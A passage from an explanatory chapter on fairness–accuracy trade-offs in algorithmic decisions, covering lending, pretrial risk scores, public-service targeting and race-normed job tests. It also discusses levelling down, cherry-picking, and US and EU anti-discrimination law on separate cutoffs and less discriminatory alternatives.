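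The ranking of the rules is more informative than the percentages, because no lender used these cutoffs and the figures don't predict what a bank would lose. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account because the higher default rate makes the difference between their two fairness measures easier to see. At a score of 620, the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2%.

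### Pretrial release in Broward County

Judges in Broward County, Florida, see a risk score called COMPAS when they decide whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants to train a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model did not use race, and it predicted slightly better than COMPAS.

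They then compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The safest of these rules applies the same risk-score cutoff to everybody. It detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for violence, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

| Condition | Detainees whom the safest rule would release | Estimated rise in violent crime |
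|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not reoffend | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The first condition is demographic parity. The second is equal opportunity if release counts as the positive decision, as granting a loan does in the lending examples.

For every 1,000 defendants, demographic parity would mean detaining 51 people whom the safest rule releases and releasing 51 riskier people in their place. No court used any of these rules. The estimates are averages over 100 random splits of the data, with about 1,000 defendants in each test set, and the table has no margins of error. Cruz and Hardt excluded COMPAS data from their benchmark because of measurement errors, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

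### Public services with few places

A unit in the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office wanted to prepare social service plans, as an alternative to ordinary sentencing, for people likely to return with another minor offence. Staff could prepare perhaps 150 plans at a time. In *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) ranked 415,614 people with more than one earlier case or jail booking. Only 4.4% of them had a new case or booking in the first half of 2017, but 109 of the top 150 did, so the list's **precision**, the share of people on it who had a new case or booking, was 72.7%.

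The measure of fairness was **recall**, or the true positive rate, which here is the share of the people who returned that the list had picked out. The top 150 included 0.66% of the white people who returned and up to 0.81% in other groups, but Hispanic people were clearly under-represented. Cutoffs that equalised recall reduced precision to 70.7%, a difference of three people.

Alternatively, the office could keep everyone on the original list and add people from the other groups until each group's recall was close to 0.81%, which would take 218 plans instead of 150. The researchers also offered a version with higher recall for groups whose members return more often, which might narrow the differences in return rates over time. This version had the same precision with 150 plans, or required 228 plans if everyone on the original list kept their place. In 2020 the office was still exploring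 how to use the predictions in its daily work.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested the same approach on four more problems.

| Programme | Records | Outcome and how common it is | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 61,192 people | Jail booking within a year, 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
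| Housing inspections, San José, California | 4,593 properties | Violation within a year, 43% | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | 801,242 students | Not returning to school, 25% | 10,000 | Students old for their grade, and others |
| Help for school fundraising, United States | 210,310 projects | Missing the funding goal, 24% | 1,000 | Schools with more and less poverty |

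They set the cutoffs on one period's cases and tested them on a later period's, as an agency would have to do, and repeated this for five to ten periods per problem. Before adjustment, recall in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity between groups reached 250%. After adjustment, recall was much more equal, and average precision differed by less than one percentage point in every problem. With so few periods, a statistical test could easily fail to detect a small loss, but the measured differences were small. When the researchers adjusted every candidate model in Johnson County, precision fell by only 0.06 points on average.

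Simple cutoffs also compared well with two more elaborate methods. The first, an idea from Dwork and colleagues, chooses the best model for each group. It was no more precise and equalised recall less well for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of the Johnson County data. It did as well as simple cutoffs when the researchers resampled the data to raise that share above 20%, so the group's small size was probably the problem. The second, an in-processing method, limits the gap in error rates during training. Selecting the 500 people with the highest scores from this method was no fairer than doing so with ordinary scores, because the method limits the gap at its own cutoff, not at the one that selects 500 people.

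The first three problems came from work with public agencies, and San José ran a four-month field trial that confirmed the model's predictions. But the evidence on adjusted cutoffs comes from past records in all four problems.

### Ranking job seekers within their own group

State employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests of cognitive, perceptual and motor skills, to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. About 30 state agencies gave it to some 600,000 people a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*. Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* reports that, on average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. Referring people in order of score would have left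 out most Black applicants.

In 1981 the US Employment Service gave the states a different scoring system, according to Reason's *Testscam* (1991), an article hostile to the practice. It worked like this:

1. The office converted an applicant's test results into a score for each of five families of jobs.
2. It looked up each score in a table for the applicant's group (Black, Hispanic or other), which gave a percentile rank within that group.
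3. It referred applicants to employers in order of percentile.

In an example from the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*, a score of 300 for jobs such as accountant, nurse or engineer was converted to the 87th percentile for a Black applicant, the 74th for a Latino applicant and the 47th for a white applicant. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group.

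This amounts to setting a separate cutoff for each group. In one job family, referring everyone at or above the 70th percentile meant a cutoff of 283 for Black applicants and 327 for white applicants. Referral rates are equal, as demographic parity requires, if the applicants resemble the workers whose scores were used to build the tables. But when the National Academies tried the tables on workers in 72 jobs, with a cutoff that accepted half of the majority workers, the median acceptance rate for minority workers was 55%.

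The National Academies examined the system because the Justice Department had threatened to sue over it. In 1986 the Employment Service agreed not to extend the system until the review was complete. The review appeared in 1989, and its chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* estimates how the adjustment affected the quality of referrals.

The test was a weak predictor of job performance. The correlation between unadjusted scores and supervisors' ratings was about 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Within-group scoring lowered it to 0.20. It also raised the share of minority applicants referred from 4% to 20% when the cutoff referred 20% of majority applicants. Some of the data suggested that the test slightly overestimated Black workers' performance. If it did, within-group scoring lowered the correlation from 0.23 to 0.18 and raised the share of minority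 applicants referred from 3% to 18%.

A standard formula turns these correlations into the performance of the average person hired. The table gives it in standard deviations above the average applicant, assuming that employers hire in order of score.

| Share of applicants hired | Unadjusted, then within-group | The same, if the test overestimates Black workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.24, 0.22 | 0.25, 0.20 |
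| 1 in 5 | 0.31, 0.28 | 0.32, 0.25 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.47, 0.37 |

The National Academies called the loss trivial when employers hire one applicant in three, but warned that it matters more when they hire one in ten or twenty. Even at one in twenty, the adjustment lowers the average hire's performance only from about the 67th percentile to the 66th, or from the 68th to the 64th under the less favourable assumption.

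The loss would be larger with a test that predicted performance better. If the correlation within each group were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the same calculation shows the overall correlation falling from 0.43 to 0.39, about twice as much. Gottfredson argues that the review chose statistical corrections that understated how well the test predicts performance, which would make the loss from the adjustment look smaller than it was.

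The review also considered a slightly smaller adjustment, which gives equally good workers the same chance of referral regardless of group. This is a version of equalised odds for graded performance. It adds $(1-r^2)$ times the difference between the groups' average scores, where $r$ is the correlation between test scores and job performance. At $r=0.3$, that is 91% of the full adjustment, so equalised odds and demographic parity lead to nearly the same cutoffs when the test is a weak predictor.

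A study of 136 carpenters illustrates how a single test cutoff can affect white and Black workers differently. Of the carpenters whose supervisors rated their work good, 85% of the white workers and 50% of the Black workers passed the test. But among those who passed, 13% of the white workers and 38% of the Black workers had poor ratings. The numbers are small (only 13 Black carpenters passed), and the reviewers chose the cutoffs arbitrarily.

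The review recommended keeping some form of adjustment. It also suggested that the office refer everybody who qualified on either the unadjusted or the adjusted score, a compromise similar to the longer list in Los Angeles. In its example, an employer who asked for four candidates would get six. Nobody would lose a referral, but each person referred would face more competition.

The practice ended because Congress banned such adjustments in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, not because of the loss in performance. In December of that year, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Policy on Selection and Referral Techniques for Employment and Training Programs* (1991) ordered the offices to stop. The National Academies later recorded that the offices could still use the test, but not as the only factor in a referral.

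### Why the losses differ so much

Some of the difference comes from the units. Suppose one in ten of the people released under Broward County's safest rule commits a violent crime. A 9% rise would then mean about six more people per 1,000 defendants committing one. Because the number of detainees is fixed, the court would also jail about six more people who would not have committed a violent crime. Accuracy would fall by roughly 1.3 percentage points, which sounds much milder than 9% more violent crime.

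In El Salvador, on the other hand, a one-point loss of precision would mean 100 fewer correct choices in filling the 10,000 places. That would add about 200 mistakes among the roughly 300,000 students in a year's cohort, lowering accuracy by about 0.07 percentage points.

When a programme can select only a few people, there is little disparity to remove, at least in percentage points. In Los Angeles, no group's recall was above 0.81%, so the gap between any two groups was less than one point, however large the ratio between their recall rates. In El Salvador, a list with about twice the precision of random choice would reach about 7% of the students who drop out. In Broward County, by contrast, the single cutoff left gaps of 18 and 22 points.

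With a fixed number of places, the loss of precision is the share of the list that changes multiplied by the difference between the people removed and the people added in their chance of needing help. If a tenth of the list changes and the people added are 20 percentage points less likely to need help, precision falls by two points. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that both numbers are small for short lists, because people just below the cutoff are nearly as likely to need help as those just above it. They expect larger losses with longer lists, but in Johnson County they found almost no loss at any list length they tried, so the idea remains a guess.

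The National Academies' warning about choosy employers seems to suggest the opposite. The loss in the table above is per person hired, and it nearly doubles when employers hire one in twenty applicants instead of one in three. The loss per applicant falls by about 70%, because far fewer people are hired. Accuracy measures mistakes per applicant and precision measures them per place, so when places are scarce, the same adjustment can look like a small loss in accuracy but a large loss in precision.

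Demographic parity, which ignores differences in base rates, costs the lender in the credit study four times as much as equal opportunity. In Broward County the two are much closer, at 9% and 7%. One likely reason is that the court detains the same number of people under every rule, while the lender may have to make many extra loans that lose money. The public-service studies equalised recall and did not require equal selection rates.

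Equalised odds is so expensive in the credit study because the score predicts better for some groups than for others. Rodolfa and colleagues think their models may have predicted about equally well for each group, and they expect bigger losses where the features are much less predictive for one group than for another.

**Full or partial parity.** All the loss figures here are for rules that aim for complete equality on the chosen measure. Closing half the gap would normally cause less than half the loss, because the frontier is steepest near full equality.

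### Missing outcomes and biased labels

Selective labels are a problem in most of these records, because outcomes are recorded only for some people. The Broward County data include people who were arrested for violence within two years and people who spent two years outside jail without such an arrest. They leave out defendants who were locked up for much of that period. If judges detained the most dangerous high scorers for reasons that the data don't contain, the high scorers who remain are less dangerous than those detained, and the estimated rise in violent crime would be too low.

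The credit data have less of this problem than a single bank's files would. Someone refused by one lender may still have a credit card from another, and the data include any default on it. But how people handle their existing debts is only a guide to how they would have handled a loan they never got.

For the employment test, the National Academies had ratings only for people who already held the jobs. These figures include no comparison of the later performance of workers referred under the two scoring systems. The estimate of how much the rule lowered performance was therefore calculated rather than observed, even though the Employment Service used the rule for years.

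Acting on a prediction can also hide whether it was right. If an unemployed person joins a training programme and then finds work, nobody can tell whether they would have found it anyway, so nobody can measure the recall of the predictions. Rodolfa and colleagues avoided this problem in Los Angeles because the office would use a person's plan only after that person returned with a new case. In Johnson County, outreach is meant to happen before the next booking, so if it prevented that booking, a correct prediction would look like a false alarm.

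Biased labels can make a fair rule seem to reduce accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups commit a minor offence, but the police arrest half the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other, so the recorded rates are 10% and 5%. Jailing one fewer person from the more heavily policed group and one more from the other then appears to prevent fewer offences, although the true number prevented is the same.

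Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this matters less for violent crime, because the racial make-up of those arrested is close to what victims report. In Los Angeles, it made sense to predict new cases because the plans take effect only when there is one, but new cases would be the wrong measure of who commits crime. Supervisors' ratings may also be biased, which is one reason the National Academies gave little weight to signs that the test overestimated Black workers' job performance.

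Past records also can't show how people would respond to a new rule. The National Academies expected some applicants to claim minority status at the employment office but not at work if the test became an important route to a job. Corbett-Davies and colleagues count only immediate costs and benefits, and note that lending more to minorities might eventually make up for past under-investment in their communities. A study of past defaults would include the early losses on those loans but not any later gains.

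## Objections to treating groups differently, and the law

With the demographic parity cutoffs for λ = 0.1 in the worked population, an applicant with a score of 0.40 gets a loan if they are in group 0 but is refused if they are in group 1. At exact parity, the lender refuses people in group 1 who have a 65% chance of repaying and lends to people in group 0 who will almost certainly default. A refused applicant in group 1 can point out that nothing in their finances explains the decision.

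### Same score, different decision

This complaint is hard to answer when the scores are accurate for both groups, because two people with a score of 0.40 are then equally likely to repay, and repayment is the lender's only stated concern. It is much easier to answer when the lender applies the cutoffs to a raw feature. In the worked population, the same $x$ implies a much better chance of repayment in group 0 than in group 1, and the most accurate pair of cutoffs on $x$ requires at least an even chance of repayment from everyone. A single cutoff on $x$ would look more equal but would require a far higher chance of repayment from group 0 than from group 1.

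Someone who objects on the principle of equal treatment has to say what should be equal. That principle can justify separate cutoffs on a feature that predicts repayment differently in each group, because the cutoffs correct for the difference. Separate cutoffs on an accurate probability of repayment need a justification beyond equal treatment, such as the argument that the repayment record itself reflects past injustice.

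Supporters of separate rules usually also argue that a single rule spreads mistakes unevenly. Among the Broward County defendants who were not later arrested for violence, the single risk cutoff would jail Black people more than twice as often as white people. Objectors can reply that equalising those rates is unfair to the lower-risk white defendants who would be jailed while some higher-risk Black defendants were released. Both sides describe the numbers correctly, but they disagree about whether fairness means treating individuals with the same risk alike or jailing innocent people at the same rate in each group.

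Wilms and Heitz found in an experiment that a model had learned group-specific cutoffs without ever seeing the group label. They ask whether such a model is discriminatory if explicit separate cutoffs are, and, if so, what remains of the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Their finding could support either allowing explicit cutoffs or forbidding models that imitate them. One practical advantage of explicit cutoffs is that a person who is refused can find out what the rule was.

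### Making one group worse off and helping nobody

In the earlier example of equalised odds, the lender achieved equality between the two groups only by making worse decisions about the more predictable one, which did not help the other. Philosophers call this levelling down.

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, work out when narrowing the gap in error between two groups requires raising error for both. They plot each rule's error in one group against its error in the other. One rule beats another if it is no worse on the error in each group and the gap between those errors, and better on at least one of these three measures. Their frontier consists of the rules that no other rule beats. Because the gap counts separately, the frontier can include a rule with higher error for both groups than another rule on it, provided its gap is smaller.

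Whether it does depends on the inputs. For any set of inputs, each group has a decision rule that is best for it. The inputs are **group-balanced** if each group has a lower error than the other group under its own best rule, and **group-skewed** if the same group has the lower error under both rules.

Their numerical example of skewed inputs has a Red group and a Blue group, and a score that is either high or low. Half of each group is actually positive. Following the score gives an error of 25% for the Red group and 33% for the Blue group, and no other rule is better for either group. Suppose a regulator wants equal errors and the rule can't use group membership. Following the score for half the people and tossing a coin for the rest halves the gap, but raises the errors to 37.5% and 41.7%. The gap disappears only when the rule ignores the score, which gives both groups an error of 50%.

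As an example of balanced inputs, they suggest a lender that knows only how often people change address. Frequent moves might be a good sign among high earners, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign among low earners, who move after evictions. Suppose half of each group moves often. Among high earners, 80% of frequent movers and 30% of the others repay. Among low earners, 30% of frequent movers and 80% of the others repay.

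| Rule for everyone | Error, high earners | Error, low earners |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only frequent movers | 25% | 75% |
| Approve everyone | 45% | 45% |
| Approve only the others | 75% | 25% |

Moving towards equality from either end of this table helps one group and harms the other. Liang and colleagues prove that with group-balanced inputs, a proposal that raises both groups' errors to narrow the gap is never on the frontier, so nobody who cares about accuracy and fairness in their sense has a reason to choose it. With group-skewed inputs, the frontier normally includes a stretch where narrowing the gap requires raising both errors. *Algorithm Design* (2026), the version published in the Journal of Political Economy in May 2026, describes raising both errors as "justified" exactly when inputs are skewed, which means only that someone who puts enough weight on the gap could prefer it.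 Some people do have such preferences. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits in which 31% of subjects chose a more equal division that left everyone with less.

A decision-maker who can use group membership can set each group's error independently. The low earners and the high earners can then both have an error of 25%, which removes the conflict. In the Red and Blue example, reversing a random sixth of the decisions in the Red group raises its error to 33%, the same as the Blue group's. This is much better than 50% for everyone, but it is pure levelling down. Liang and colleagues prove that when the rule can use group membership, the worse-off group has its lowest achievable error at every point on the frontier. Points on the frontier differ only in how much the decision-maker raises the other group's error.

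This result concerns gaps in error and doesn't carry over to every kind of parity. Closing the equal opportunity gap in the worked population gave loans to more of group 0's repayers, so some people gained. The levelling-down objection is therefore strong against equal accuracy, and against equalised odds when one group is harder to predict, but much weaker against equal opportunity.

Liang and colleagues also looked at two sets of medical records. The first covers 48,784 patients, and the task is to predict who will have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year. The best rule for Black patients has an error of 4.2% for them and 1.9% for White patients. The best rule for White patients has errors of 4.9% and 1.8%. White patients have the lower error under both rules, so the inputs are skewed. With linear rules, equalising the errors would cause so many mistakes that a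 hospital interested only in accuracy would do better to ignore every patient's data. The second dataset has 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, and the task is to predict readmission. The error was about 39% for both women and men under either group's best rule, so there was almost no trade-off between the groups.

One answer to the objection is to drop the requirement of strict equality, an early proposal that Balashankar, Lees and colleagues made in *What is Fair?* (2019). In their synthetic example, the best classifier with equal accuracy is right 60% of the time in both groups, while another is right 71% of the time in one group and 63% in the other. They would choose the second because both groups do better. They look for a rule that no other rule beats in every group, and whose accuracy falls short of each group's best achievable accuracy by about the same proportion.

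Levelling down can also happen by accident. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained logistic regressions on three subsamples of census employment data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They added a penalty for unfairness to the training objective and gradually increased its weight. In all three subsamples, the models moved well away from the frontier of group losses, meaning that a different model could have lowered the loss for one sex without raising it for the other. This shows that accidental levelling down happens, but three subsamples, one type of model and one penalty are too few to estimate how often.

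Leaving that frontier can be reasonable. If the inputs are skewed, a model with higher losses for both groups may still be on Liang and colleagues' frontier because its gap is narrower. Tanji and colleagues rule such models out. Their method trains a model on a weighted sum of the groups' losses and adjusts the weights to optimize the chosen fairness measure. Every model it considers is on the frontier of group losses, so neither group's loss could be reduced without raising the other's. But this means the method can't close some gaps. In the Red and Blue example, a single rule is best for both groups, so changing the weights has no effect and the gap remains at 8 points.

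### Picking the worse candidate

A group-specific rule can also be unfair to members of the group it is meant to help. In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders (2024) say that a rule **cherry-picks** if it approves someone while refusing a member of the same group who is more likely to succeed. They show that optimisation can produce such a rule even when nobody intends to deceive, although people usually discuss cherry-picking as a trick for passing a fairness audit.

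Their example is a college that must have the same precision for men and women, meaning the same share of admitted students who go on to succeed. Precision is lower for men, because the college has been lenient with them and strict with women. Suppose precision for men is two thirds, and the college admits 40 women, 36 of whom will succeed. Either of two policies would bring precision for women down to exactly two thirds. The college could lower the cutoff for women and admit 56 more, if the next women in line each have an even chance of succeeding. Or it could admit 14 women who are certain to drop out. An overworked college that counts every new student as a burden will prefer to admit the 14.

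The risk of cherry-picking depends on the fairness measure. Favier and Calders prove that for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, there is always a best rule that doesn't cherry-pick. This holds for any performance score that never penalises a reduction in errors, not only accuracy. Other fairness measures compare how well the rule performs in each group, using a quantity such as precision that improves whenever either kind of error falls. For nearly all of these, they prove that there are some groups and some performance score for which every best rule cherry-picks.

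The proof shows that bad cases exist, though Favier and Calders caution that cherry-picking isn't universal. Their own numerical example is a little awkward. If the college considers admission worthwhile only for students with more than a two-thirds chance of success, its best policy is to admit no women, because admitting a group with a precision of two thirds is a net loss. Favier and Calders still expect the problem to arise fairly often in practice, because the proof requires only a minority for whom predictions are worse, which is common.

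The result that demographic parity avoids cherry-picking also assumes that the rule can tell the groups apart. In the worked population, the best group-blind rule for equalised odds lent to people with very low $x$ and refused others in the same group who were much more likely to repay. The hair-length model made similar decisions under a demographic parity limit. Banning use of the group label can therefore lead to cherry-picking even under demographic parity.

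Favier and Calders recommend training the most reliable scores possible, then applying fairness policy through openly chosen cutoffs. They warn against setting cutoffs on scores trained to be fair, because such scores may already rank weaker candidates above stronger ones. The cutoffs would then seem unproblematic only because the scores hide the true ranking.

### American law

The main legal obstacle to separate cutoffs in hiring is the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which ended within-group scoring at the Employment Service. It forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cutoffs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, whatever the motive and however small the adjustment. The Act doesn't define an employment-related test, so it's arguable whether a program that ranks CVs counts as one. Even if it doesn't, Title VII of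 the Civil Rights Act of 1964 separately bans treating applicants differently because of these traits. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof when they sue under Title VII.

In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination on grounds that include race, sex, marital status and age. Regulation B, which implements it, bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit decision, apart from narrow exceptions. A separate cutoff by race would break that rule. Lenders may, however, use age in a statistically sound scoring system if the system doesn't count being 62 or older against an applicant, and they may favour applicants of that age. A lender can therefore set a lower cutoff for these older applicants but not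 for women. Outside mortgages, Regulation B also generally stops lenders from asking about race or sex, so many of them lack the labels they would need to trace a frontier.

University admissions have also moved away from using group membership since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard. Liang and colleagues argue that, oddly, a ban on using group membership can create a reason to throw away useful information about everyone. Suppose a test predicts success perfectly for one group and is right 60% of the time for the other. If a university can use group membership, it can add noise to the first group's results until both groups have an error of 40%. If it can't, a regulator who cares only about the gap in error between the groups will prefer to ban the test, which leaves both groups with an error of 50%.

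These rules concern **disparate treatment**, which means deciding on the basis of a protected trait. American law also recognises **disparate impact**, where a policy that looks neutral has worse results for one group. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, set out the three steps of such a case:

1. The person suing shows that the policy produces a disparity, such as a lower approval rate for women.
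2. The firm may answer that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The person suing can still win by pointing to a **less discriminatory alternative**, a policy that would meet the need equally well with less disparity.

When Laufer and colleagues wrote, several federal and state regulators had told firms to search for such alternatives while developing their models. Federal policy has since reversed. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending Regulation B to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't support disparate-impact claims. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own civil rights rules for organisations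 that receive federal money.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact under Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, in the same Act that banned separate test cutoffs. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court read the Fair Housing Act as allowing disparate-impact claims too. In lending, these claims are more vulnerable to a change of regulation, because the credit statute doesn't explicitly provide for them.

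### European law

EU directives make a similar distinction. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and the law permits it only in narrow cases. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and a firm can defend it by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The directives on race and sex cover goods and services such as loans, while the one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work.

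EU member states may allow positive action to make up for past disadvantage, but the Court of Justice has limited it. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the court rejected a Swedish rule that, much like a lower cutoff, gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified ones. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it struck down the exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics. So European law can forbid separate rules even when they make predictions more accurate.

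Nobody can measure or correct a gap between groups without knowing who is in them, but European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. To address this, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for hiring and credit scoring, process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems beyond their original date of August 2026.

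The permission covers finding and correcting bias, but it creates no exception to the ban on direct discrimination. A bank could use ethnicity data to draw its frontier and choose a better model. It would still need another legal basis to apply a different cutoff to each ethnic group.

### A frontier as evidence

Wilms and Heitz present their frontier as a benchmark for the third step of a disparate-impact case. If the firm's rule falls well short of the frontier, another rule would have been just as accurate with a smaller gap between the groups.

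A rule that sets a separate cutoff for each group may be illegal. In the example population, the best single cutoff on $x$ leaves a gap in approval rates of about 38 points. Separate cutoffs are more accurate and leave less than half that gap, so a lender using the single cutoff looks careless against a frontier traced with them. But no rule based on $x$ alone is more accurate than the lender's own, and a lender that may not use group membership has nothing as good to switch to. A firm whose rule lies on the frontier for separate cutoffs has shown that no alternative based on the same features was better, lawful or not. A firm off that frontier, however, may have had no better lawful alternative. To show that it did, the person suing needs the group-blind frontier or, better still, an actual model.

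Such models often exist. Laufer and colleagues describe research on **model multiplicity**, the finding that many models can be equally accurate overall and still make different predictions for particular people and groups. A firm can train many group-blind models, measure the disparity of each, and pick the one with the smallest disparity among those that are accurate enough. The firm then uses group labels to choose the model but not to decide any applicant's case. Timing may matter too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded the results of a promotion exam because of the race of those who had passed. It also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to make it fair to everyone.

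A court that reads "equally accurate" strictly will find no alternative when a firm already uses its most accurate permitted rule. But the frontier is usually almost flat at that point, so the firm could often narrow the gap a little with a loss of accuracy too small for any business to notice or to detect in most datasets. A court that tolerates such a loss will nearly always find an alternative.

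The choice of data is also a problem. Laufer and colleagues point out that once a model is in use, anyone with the decisions and the group labels can measure the gap in approval rates, but nobody can measure accuracy reliably, because refused applicants have no outcomes and loans take years to repay. They show that measuring accuracy on the firm's development data and disparity on its real applicants does not solve this. As long as no two applicants are identical, a rule can approve everyone in the development data who repaid, refuse everyone there who did not, and approve every real applicant. It would have perfect accuracy on the first set and no disparity on the second. No court would accept such a rule, but they argue that no sharp line separates it from ordinary models that have fitted their data too closely.

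Testing on fresh data would normally expose such a rule, but Laufer and colleagues argue that no fresh data remain by the time of a lawsuit, because whoever proposes the alternative has already seen all the data. They conclude that a court has to judge how a proposed model would perform in future, which calls for a standard of reasonableness as well as numbers. One sign of a reasonable alternative is that it is no more complicated than the firm's own model, since simpler models tend to generalize better to new cases.

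An alternative with less disparity can be possible arithmetically but hard to find. The first example's lender, with 84% accuracy and a 28-point gap in approval rates, could in principle have had 90% accuracy and no gap by approving 50 of group A's 60 repayers and no one else in that group, plus all 40 of group B's repayers and ten of its non-repayers. But it would have had to know who would repay. Laufer and colleagues work out which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible given the groups' sizes and base rates, and find that a classifier with less disparity exists in most reasonable settings. They also prove that finding one without losing performance is computationally intractable in general. They don't think this gives firms much of an excuse. In their experiments on real data, simply generating many random variants of a model sometimes reduced disparity on new cases without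 losing performance.

A statistical test can help with the uncertainty, but its design favours the firm. Liu and colleagues start from the hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists and test whether the data contradict it. With few applicants from the smaller group, the test will often fail to detect an alternative that exists, and a firm shouldn't be able to present that failure as proof of innocence. Their definition is also demanding, since it requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately. It would exclude a rule that is slightly less accurate for one group and much more accurate for the other, even though that rule might serve the business better.

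The firm is in the best position to produce good evidence, because during development it can still set aside data not used to build any candidate model. A court would learn more from a record of the models the firm tried, with the accuracy and disparity of each on those data, than from a frontier drawn years later by either side's expert.
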